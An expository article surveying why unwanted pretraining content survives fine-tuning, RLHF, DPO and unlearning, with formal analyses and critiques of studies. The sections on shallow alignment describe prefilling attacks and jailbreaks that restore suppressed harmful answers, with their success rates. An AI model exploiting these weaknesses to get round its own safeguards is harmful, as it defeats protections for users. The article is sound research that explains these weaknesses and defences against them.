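# Why undesirable pretraining content survives fine-tuning and safety training in language models

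## What pretraining leaves in a model and what counts as removing it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Developers train it first on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, and then on much smaller collections that turn it into an assistant. The web pages include abuse, prejudice, instructions for dangerous work, private details and copyrighted passages. Developers filter out some of this beforehand and use the later training to make the rest appear less often, but the finished models still produce it under some conditions. Researchers have used several quite different methods to study how much of the unwanted material stays in a model, in what form, and whether any later training can remove it. The answers depend a good deal on what "remove" means.

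### From raw text to assistant

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In next-token prediction, the model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes when it makes a prediction from a particular input. Whatever a model retains from training is therefore stored in its weights, and it appears in the activations only when an input triggers it.

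Training changes the weights by gradient steps. The training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and computes a loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is large wherever the model gave little probability to the token that actually followed. Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and in the simplest version the program moves every weight a small distance the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the distance. No document gets a place of its own in this procedure. Each one nudges billions of weights slightly, on top of the nudges from all the others, which is why nobody can delete a web page from a model the way one deletes a file.

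Pretraining repeats the gradient step over trillions of tokens and produces the base model, which continues any kind of text, including unpleasant text. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to example prompts paired with the answers developers want, usually counting only the answer tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and gradient steps then make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Refusal training can apply any of these methods to harmful requests paired with answers that decline them.

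RLHF and DPO both hold the model near its starting point, and the usual measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible answers it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows as $P$ favours answers that $Q$ makes unlikely. Suppose a base model responds abusively to some kind of prompt 4 times in 100, and fine-tuning brings this to zero while leaving the relative odds of all other answers alone. The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is then $\log(1/0.96)$, or about 0.04, which is very little. (It is not symmetric: with the two models swapped, the divergence is infinite.) A developer can get rid of an unwanted output entirely while staying close by this measure. The measure also covers only outputs, so it carries no direct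 information about what has happened to the weights.

The DPO objective shows the same orientation towards outputs. In the form that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give in *Olmo 3*, the objective rests on how much likelier an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has become since DPO began, averaged over the answer's length $|y|$:

$$r(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

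Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO. Training maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_c) - r(y_r)\,]\big),$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and the rejected answer, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of an implicit KL penalty. The objective rewards a wider gap between the two answers than the frozen copy had. No term in it requires the model to lose the ability to produce the rejected one.

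The Allen Institute for AI published the weights of its Olmo 3 family of models, along with the data and settings for every training stage. The stages of the 7B "Think" version, which reasons step by step before it answers, compare as follows.

| Stage | Amount of training | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining (selected code, mathematics and question-answering text) | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
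| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | 45.4 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | 150,000 preference pairs | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,400 steps, each with 8 answers to each of 64 prompts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The three stages behind the base model total about 6.08 trillion tokens, some 134 times the SFT stage. This ratio understates the gap, because the SFT total includes prompt tokens that do not count towards the loss, as *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on a successor model, notes. The DPO pairs would come to under 5 billion tokens if every answer ran to the maximum length. The final stage is not RLHF in the classic sense, because most of its rewards come from checking whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Other open models have similar proportions. For SmolLM3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis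 via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion pretraining tokens, 3.2 trillion midtraining tokens and 37.5 billion post-training tokens.

Fine-tuning data is a small part of the training data, and safety material is a small part of the fine-tuning data. Of the roughly 2.8 million prompts that survived filtering for the Think SFT data, about 90,000 came from the three sets that deal with refusal and harmful requests (CoCoNot, WildGuard and WildJailbreak). The training stages are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Olmo 3's midtraining already includes instructions and reasoning traces. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) also report mixing about 3 billion tokens of instruction-formatted data into the "cooldown" of their continued pretraining, a late phase in which the learning rate falls. When they repeated that data five times, benchmark scores rose but safety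 behaviour got worse, which they attribute to overfitting on the small refusal subsets.

The imbalance in these numbers makes it plausible that much of pretraining persists beneath later training, but does not prove it, because a short stage can change behaviour a great deal. In the 7B Instruct version of Olmo 3, DPO alone raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model judges chat answers, from 21.8 to 43.3.

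### Knowledge, passages and dispositions

"Undesirable content" covers things that sit in a model in different ways, and the experiments on them use different yardsticks.

Dangerous knowledge is the ability to explain or carry out something harmful, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network. Researchers usually measure it with questions that have correct answers. The boundaries of this knowledge are vague. For example, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must "forget" bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. A model may also infer a fact that appeared in none of its training documents from other things it knows.

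Verbatim passages are strings that a model reproduces word for word, such as song lyrics, pages of a novel or a person's telephone number. They are easy to check by comparing the output with the original, but their source in the training data is hard to find. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that a person who wants a model to stop reciting a song does not know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a corpus of trillions of tokens contribute to the recitation. When they selected documents in the obvious way, by matching words or exact substrings, unlearning those documents often suppressed the recitation only weakly.

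An abusive style is a disposition to continue in a certain tone, and a stereotype is an association between certain words and certain groups of people. Dispositions and associations have no right answer or original text to compare an output against. A single output proves little about either, so researchers estimate rates over many samples, which they label with an automatic classifier. Listing the documents responsible is even harder, because a stereotype can build up from many sentences that look harmless individually.

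### Suppression, erasure and the never-exposed model

Suppression makes a behaviour or a piece of knowledge rarer in a model's output but leaves whatever produces it in the weights. Erasure changes the weights so that the model is no closer to the content than a never-exposed model, meaning one trained in the same way on the same data minus the unwanted material.

Yoon and colleagues set out the strict version. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part of $D$ whose influence should go. The remainder, $R = D \setminus F$, is the retain set. Training involves chance (the initial weights, the order of the documents), so training on $R$ yields a random model $\Theta_R$ with some distribution $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. A procedure that turns the original model into an updated model $\Theta'$ achieves exact unlearning if

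$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

That is rarely attainable at scale, so most work only requires $\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$, where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is a chosen distance between weights or between behaviours and $\tau$ is a tolerance. One option for $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the KL divergence.

A lower score on the forbidden material is not always better. The never-exposed model may still give partly correct answers, from general knowledge or by inference, so a model that refuses every question on the subject no longer matches it. A one-sided test is enough to judge what survives, and erasure fails this test if the model stays closer to the content than the never-exposed model is. Yoon and colleagues want a two-sided test, which a model can also fail by being further from the content than the never-exposed model. They would reserve the word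 "unlearning" for meeting that standard and use other names for refusal, output suppression and knowledge editing.

Their standard is hard to meet in practice. It requires listing $F$, which is feasible for a book but nearly impossible for a prejudice. It also requires a second pretraining run, and Ettinger and colleagues report that the base stages of their 32B model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Never-exposed models are therefore mostly small or stand-ins. *SoK* (2025), a review of the unlearning literature, similarly defends methods that aim only at suppression, on the grounds that true removal often means modifying all the weights, may make the model less useful, and can't easily be guaranteed to be complete.

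Removal can also be partial. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a level between behavioural suppression and true forgetting, at which the knowledge in the model's internal representations is weaker but not gone. It ties the levels to how much access an attacker has. Behavioural suppression holds against someone who can only send ordinary prompts, while true forgetting would have to hold against someone who has the model's weights.

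### Outputs, probes and relearning

The weakest of the three common tests measures how often a model produces the removed content when prompted about it. If the content appears and a never-exposed model would not have produced it, the removal has failed. If it does not appear, the test shows very little, because the prompts may have been the wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which paraphrase, a change of language or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a refusal) brought supposedly forgotten content back. They add a case in which even a thorough set of questions could mislead. A developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must then remove them. The model no longer answers the questions in that dataset but still solves hard problems of the same sort, so it keeps the skill that the traces may have helped to build.

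A probe tests whether a model's hidden activations still contain information that its output no longer reveals. The researcher feeds the model inputs, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to read the content from them, for instance which of several answers is correct. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses two bounds to show how the activations and the output can differ. The first is an upper bound on the information about a sensitive answer that is observable at the output. Training can push this bound very low by making the last stage of the model insensitive to the answer. The second is a lower bound on the information in the hidden activations, and it depends only on the layers before that stage. The bounds show that suppression without erasure is possible, but not how common it is. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) tried 12 removal methods and,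 for most of them, could restore most of the "unlearned" information from the internal representations. Those experiments used image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models.

A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations, can produce both false positives and false negatives. It may find information that the model never uses when writing an answer, or may itself learn the task from its training examples. It can also miss content that the chosen inputs do not activate, or that the activations hold in a form too complicated for a simple classifier. Running the same probe on a model that was never exposed to the content guards against false positives but not false negatives.

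The relearning test is the hardest to pass. Researchers train the model briefly on some of the removed content, or on related text, and measure how fast the rest returns. Suppressed content should return within a few gradient steps, whereas a model whose content was erased should relearn it only as fast as a model that was never exposed to it. Small amounts of further fine-tuning have brought back content in models that passed output tests. Comparison with a never-exposed model matters more here than in any other test, because a model with a sound knowledge of chemistry will learn a forbidden synthesis quickly even if its pretraining data never included one. Slow relearning may mean that the content is gone, or only that the developers have made the model hard to retrain, a property known as tamper resistance. Since enough training will teach a capable model nearly anything, the test can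 only measure the speed of relearning, which depends on the learning rate and the choice of text.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The question in its present form goes back at least to Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), who had only the output test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They first measured toxicity in two corpora: WebText, the roughly 8 million pages linked by Reddit users that OpenAI used to train its early model GPT-2, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. They scored the documents with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to strike readers as rude or disrespectful, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. By that measure, 2.1 percent of OpenWebText was toxic. The figure for WebText was 4.3 percent, or about 340,000 documents, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training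 documents had appeared on one forum that Reddit later quarantined.

RealToxicityPrompts prompted five models with the first halves of 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText and scored 25 continuations of each prompt for toxicity. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88 percent of the toxic prompts and 48 percent of the harmless ones. Further pretraining on non-toxic documents, from a training pool of about 150,000, reduced toxic output but did not eliminate it. The share fell to 59 percent for toxic prompts and 23 percent for harmless ones, and from 33 to 9 percent when GPT-2 wrote without a prompt. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one extremely toxic continuation (a score of 0.9).

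These results led the authors to ask whether language models can "ever fully 'forget' toxic pretraining data" through further training. They guessed that the toxicity might have persisted because the models had memorised it, or because toxic examples were more salient in training and so harder to unlearn.

The paper's own figures show why testing outputs could not settle whether the toxic content had been removed. A method called PPLM steers the activations during writing and changes no weights, so it cannot have erased anything. Yet it looks like the best method by this test, scoring 49 percent on toxic prompts and 17 percent on harmless ones, better than retraining, although it generated only 10 continuations per prompt and so had fewer chances to produce a toxic one. The classifier also adds noise. Its scores on text from GPT-2 correlated with the authors' judgements at only 0.65, and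 such classifiers are known to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

The study also lacked a model that had never been exposed to toxic text. "CTRL-Wiki", which turned toxic on 44 percent of harmless prompts, does not fill that gap. The discussion describes it as trained on just Wikipedia, but according to the methods section it is the same CTRL model that the study also tested on web text, with a control code for Wikipedia style. So it had also been trained on web text, like the other models. Nobody had trained a GPT-2 on WebText without its toxic 4.3 percent, so there was no way to tell how much of the remaining 23 percent would have occurred even with a clean corpus.

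## Theories of why later training leaves earlier learning in place

Gehman and colleagues could only guess why toxicity persisted after their further training. Later papers propose different mechanisms, based on the KL penalty in RLHF, the size of the pretraining corpus, the position of a token within an answer, and the order of the training data. All of these theories simplify real training a good deal, and some of their predictions conflict.

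### The KL penalty

Write $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ for the model at the start of RLHF, $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty. For each prompt, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, uses an equivalent form, in which training minimises a weighted sum of expected harm and the same divergence. If the model could take on any distribution over answers whatever, the best one would be

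$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so an answer with positive base probability and finite reward still has some probability at the optimum. Answers with equal reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model.

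Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to some prompt 20 percent of the time, every harmful answer has a reward of −2, every other answer has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The weight of each harmful answer shrinks by a factor of $\exp(-4)$, or about 0.018. The harmful share becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.0183}{0.2 \times 0.0183 + 0.8} \approx 0.0046,$$

or 0.46 percent. Someone who draws 1,000 answers then has a chance of $1 - 0.9954^{1000}$, about 99 percent, of getting at least one harmful one. Since all the harmful answers have the same reward, those that still appear come in the same proportions as before training.

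The optimum leaves some probability on harmful answers, even though removing a rare behaviour altogether would add little divergence in total. As training lowers that probability, each unit removed gains the same reward, but the divergence added per unit rises without limit as the probability nears zero. The optimum is the point where the gain in reward from removing a little more equals the penalty for the added divergence.

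The same arithmetic applies to a model that was never exposed to the harmful content because its developers filtered the corpus. This training subtracts 4 from the log-odds of a harmful answer, so a filtered model that began at 1 percent harmful answers would end at about 0.02 percent. Both models improve, but the odds of a harmful answer remain about 25 times as high in the exposed model as in the filtered one. At its optimum, KL-regularised training with a fixed reward leaves this ratio unchanged from pretraining.

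"Never zero" is a weak claim, because language models compute probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. Even a model never exposed to harmful content can therefore produce any string in principle. How much probability the harmful answers keep depends on the reward gap and on $\beta$. With a gap of 6.2 instead of 2, the harmful share in the example falls to about one in a million. The formula, like the KL divergence, covers only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge behind the harmful answers is still intact in the weights.

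The formula does not apply to plain SFT, which has no reward or KL term. SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the example answers. If these include nothing harmful, the ideal SFT model also produces nothing harmful on the prompts they cover, though a finite run only approaches that ideal. Young acknowledges that RLHF in practice also stops short of its optimum, and that a network with shared weights cannot set the probability of each answer independently. The harmful share may therefore be higher or lower than the formula predicts. The starting model in the formula is also often not the pretrained base model itself. In Olmo 3's DPO, for instance, the frozen copy dates from after SFT, so the 20 percent would have to be the rate at that stage.

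### Elasticity

The KL argument takes the base model's probabilities as given and does not account for how much data produced them. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the amount of data central. It models training as data compression and uses this model to derive "elasticity", a tendency of fine-tuned models to return to the pretraining distribution with further training.

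Prediction and compression are closely related. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gave probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower training loss means a shorter file. Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program that compresses all of its training sets together. They write every text as a string of zeros and ones and arrange the strings in a tree, where the weight of a branch is the share of texts that follow it. A model of limited size captures the tree only down to some depth. When there are several datasets $\mathcal{D}_i$, each branch of the combined tree has the average weight

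$$p^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|\, p^{\mathcal{D}_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|},$$

so a dataset counts in proportion to its size.

Their main theorem concerns a large pretraining set $\mathcal{D}_1$, a smaller alignment set $\mathcal{D}_2$ and a still smaller set $\mathcal{D}_3$ from later fine-tuning. Let $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is much greater than 1, and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is much less than 1. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the normalised compression rates on the first two sets, then

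$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

with both derivatives positive. The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". A rise in $\gamma$ is supposed to mean a worse fit, although the sign in the printed definition seems to be the wrong way round for this. As the later data grow, then, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. For Olmo 3's 7B Think model, with the SFT stage as the alignment set, $k$ would be about 134.

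A factor like $k$ could arise because pretraining supplies nearly all the data, which puts the combined distribution very close to the pretraining distribution. There the pretraining loss is near its minimum, where it is flat, so a small shift hardly changes it. The alignment loss is far from its own minimum, on a slope, where the same shift can change it much more. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer spring lengthens less: $F \propto k_1 \Delta l_1 = k_2 \Delta l_2$. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness ($k_1$, $k_2$), and the change in KL divergence from a dataset corresponds to the stretch ($\Delta l_1$, $\Delta l_2$).

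However, the factor depends on how the datasets overlap. If the later data consisted only of texts found in neither of the other sets, every existing text's share of the total would shrink by the same proportion. An ideal joint code would then use the same number of extra bits for each pretraining text and each alignment text, and $k$ would drop out. Ji and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the weights in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts carry most of the weight, and they name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation of their work.

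They tested for two effects. One is "resistance", which means that moving a model back towards its earlier state is easier than moving it forward. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets (general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers) and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. The gap between the second and third checkpoints was large for Llama3-8B on general instructions (0.227 against 0.323) but almost zero for Llama2-7B on truthful answers (0.1719 against 0.1721).

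A more ordinary explanation for this result is that a later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier checkpoint's state and trained on all of its data, so one would expect it to predict the earlier answers well. Also, none of the comparisons uses the base model as a destination.

"Rebound" means that a model's alignment scores fall faster when training reverses if the model has had more alignment training. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster under a small amount of negative data and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints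 with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama comparison comes closest to testing the theory because it varies the amount of pretraining data, but only by a factor of 1.5, and the checkpoints may differ in other ways.

The more serious problem is that the theorem assumes joint compression, in which a model is fitted to all three datasets at once. Real training takes them in sequence, and the most recent data often displace what came before. If a rebound experiment used 10,000 safe answers followed by 100 unsafe ones to the same sort of prompt, the safe answers would outweigh the unsafe ones by a hundred to one in a joint fit. The pretraining data might favour unsafe answers, but they would have done so before the 100 examples were added. A sharp fall in safe answers after so few examples is easier to understand if gradient steps give the latest data far more influence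 than their share of the total.

Recency cannot fully explain this either, because recency alone would make pretraining, the oldest layer, disappear first. Some evidence does suggest that models are pulled back towards their pretrained state. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each produced at the start. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.18 and 0.68 after training on examples with medium-sized gradients. The large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned versions. This fits elasticity, but the evidence is only correlational. The large-gradient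 examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, which clash with an aligned model's wordy style, so a change of format might account for part of the shift.

### Alignment as a balance of forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, drop joint compression and follow individual steps of SFT instead. They track an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model's answer belongs to whatever set counts as aligned. In their analysis, the change in $S$ after a small step depends on the sum of a "rebound force" and a "driving force". The idea is simplest for one-token answers, on the assumption that training on one token leaves the scores of the others alone. Let $a_i$ be the probability of token $i$ among the model's aligned answers, $b_i$ its probability among the rest, and $p_i$ its frequency in the new training data. Then

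$$F_{\mathrm{rebound}} = -S \sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S) \sum_i b_i^2, \qquad F_{\mathrm{drive}} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\, p_i.$$

The sums of squares measure how narrow a distribution is. For refusals, $\sum a_i^2$ is 1 if a model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it spreads them evenly over ten. With $S = 0.95$ and $\sum b_i^2 = 0.1$, the rebound force is about −0.95 for the model with one refusal token and −0.09 for the model with ten. The theory therefore predicts that relying on a stock refusal phrase makes a model's alignment fragile.

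The rebound term is the part of the SFT gradient that subtracts the model's current probabilities, and it includes no pretraining data. It changes sign when most answers are misaligned, so a strongly misaligned model should be as easy to reverse as a strongly aligned one. A pull towards the pretraining corpus would not by itself explain this.

Huang and colleagues tested this on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, they trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. In another, they trained models first on data that causes "emergent misalignment", broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, and then on harmless data. In both cases, scores quickly returned to the starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. They also varied the safety data from a single refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained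 on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when both groups started the second stage with the same score. This also happened when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety, which contained no unsafe answers for the models to learn from.

One further result is hard to explain as a simple return to the pretraining distribution. After reversing a model's behaviour, the researchers picked checkpoints whose scores matched the original baseline and trained them on the first dataset again. Models that had initially trained longer on that dataset relearned it faster. The initial fine-tuning had left a trace in the model that the score did not show, as pretraining also seems to do.

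The theory applies only if the pattern of interaction between examples (the "kernel") stays roughly stable during training. Huang and colleagues expect this to hold for fine-tuning on limited data, but not for pretraining. They also could not measure the two forces in a real model, so their experiments test only the direction of the predictions. The theory explains why one round of fine-tuning undoes another so easily much better than it explains why pretraining survives both.

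### Shallow alignment

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that an aligned model differs from its base model mainly in the first few tokens of its response. After those tokens, according to Young's summary, the KL divergence between the two models falls rapidly to near zero. This makes aligned models vulnerable to prefilling, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

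Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the gradient-selection experiment, repeated the measurement in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). For Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 some twenty tokens in, which is still well above zero. They also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

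The presence of base-favoured tokens in these counts does not show that training was incomplete, because any two distributions that differ must each favour some tokens. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the aligned version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the difference may be unrelated to alignment. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were the end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and dots, few of which are harmful in themselves. In this measurement, the base model's formatting patterns largely account for what persists at later positions.

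In a second experiment, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured during generation, in proportion to how strongly it favoured them. The success rate of attacks that prefilled four tokens fell from 47.5 percent to 0.2 percent. The change kept the model's predictions far from the base model's at every position, so the result supports the idea that prefilling exploits the similarity between the two models later in the answer, but it does not show that the formatting tokens were responsible.

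Young offers a proof of why training should produce this pattern. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for a complete answer $y$, and let $h_t$ be the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens, when the model itself writes the rest. The gradient of expected harm with respect to the weights $\theta$ is then exactly

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

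The second quantity in the covariance, called the score function, gives the direction in which to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely. Position $t$ contributes to the gradient only if expected harm varies with the choice of token there. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful the answer is. After the harm horizon, $h_t$ no longer depends on the next token, so the covariance is zero and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

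A two-token answer is enough to show this. The first token is "Sure" with probability 0.2 or "Sorry" with probability 0.8. After "Sure", the second token is "first" with probability 0.7 or "take" with probability 0.3. An answer that begins with "Sure" has harm 1 whatever the second token is, and one that begins with "Sorry" has harm 0. One weight controls the log-odds of "Sure", and another controls the log-odds of "first" after "Sure".

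For the first weight, the score function is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ when the token is "Sure" and $-0.2$ when it is "Sorry". The average score is always zero, so the covariance is the average of harm times score, which is $0.2 \times 1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0 \times (-0.2) = 0.16$. For the second weight, the harm is 1 with either token, so the covariance is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$. Training therefore lowers the probability of "Sure" but leaves the second weight unchanged. If an attacker then supplies "Sure", the model continues with "first" 70 percent of the time, as the base model would.

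Real answers are seldom so clear-cut, because a model can still refuse after a bad start. Suppose the token after "Sure" is either "first", which makes the answer harmful, or "but", which leads into a refusal and makes it harmless, and that "but" has a probability of 5 percent. The second weight's gradient is then $0.2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0095$, which is no longer exactly zero, as in the theorem, but is 16 times smaller than the first weight's 0.152. It also shrinks as training succeeds, because the model writes "Sure" less often and so is trained less often on what follows it. Once "Sure" has fallen to one answer in a thousand, the second weight's gradient is below 0.00005. For such intermediate cases, Young proves that a position's gradient grows at most with the square root of the variance in harm that the token there accounts for.

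Another difficulty is that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, uses the same weights at every position, so a change that makes "Sorry" more likely at the start also alters what happens later. Young accepts that the aligned model may differ from its base beyond the horizon, but shows that the differences there are uncorrelated with harm. This almost follows from the definition, since harm no longer varies beyond the horizon. The result does not settle whether changing the shared weights makes the model better or worse at continuing an opening it would never have written itself. It also concerns only where training applies pressure, and a base model may already behave safely at later positions.

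The proof covers objectives that score an answer as a whole. In SFT on refusals, by contrast, every token of the refusal adds to the loss. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the outcome is nevertheless similar for SFT and for DPO. Once an answer has begun "I cannot", even a base model can predict the rest of a refusal, and tokens that a model already predicts well produce small gradients. If the base model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

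The models they measured were far from meeting that condition. On 256 harmful instructions, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token of a ready-made answer rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. The bound is very weak at $\epsilon = 0.5$, so Lyu and colleagues claim only a soft version of the assumption. A simpler point may matter more for SFT, which is that training never includes a position that follows a harmful opening if all the example answers are refusals from the first word.

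### Training on recoveries from a bad start

Developers can add such positions by training on examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal, as Qi and colleagues proposed. When Bach and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 23 to 0.8 percent. The success rate of an attack that searches for disruptive strings to append to the prompt fell from 51 to 1.6 percent.

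Recovery training escapes the zero-gradient result because it changes the objective. Young adds a penalty for failing to produce a "recovery token", such as "Sorry", after harmful openings drawn from some fixed collection. Since these openings no longer depend on what the model would write by itself, the signal does not fade as the model learns to start well. Beyond the harm horizon, the best distribution for the next token is

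$$P^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto P_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \exp\!\big(b_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_t \in R]\big),$$

where $R$ is the set of recovery tokens, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $b_t$ is the strength of the penalty at that position. This is the formula from KL-regularised RLHF again, with recovery in place of reward.

The consequences are also the same. The penalty adds $b_t$ to the log-odds of recovering. With $b_t = 4$, a base model that recovers 1 percent of the time would recover about 36 percent of the time after training, but one that recovers once in 10,000 times would reach only about 0.5 percent. The penalty may have to be stronger the further an answer has gone into harmful detail. When the model fails to recover, the tokens outside $R$ have the same relative probabilities as in the base model, because they all have the same multiplier.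 Recovery training can therefore make alignment deeper, in the sense of reaching later positions, while leaving the harmful continuation as the base model learned it.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of opening included in the training collection. Holding the model away from its base at every position also means that total divergence grows with the length of the answer, and Young suggests that this may reduce the model's fluency or knowledge.

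### Retrain equivalence and the order of training

Unlearning differs from the training discussed so far because it aims to remove content rather than improve behaviour. Its usual target is "retrain equivalence", which means that the model's predictions match those of a model never exposed to the content. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common class of methods, called "local" unlearning, cannot reach this target for every model trained in stages. Local methods use only gradients computed on the forget set, the data to be unlearned. The simplest example is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on that set. Local methods are attractive because they avoid going back to trillions of tokens of retained data.

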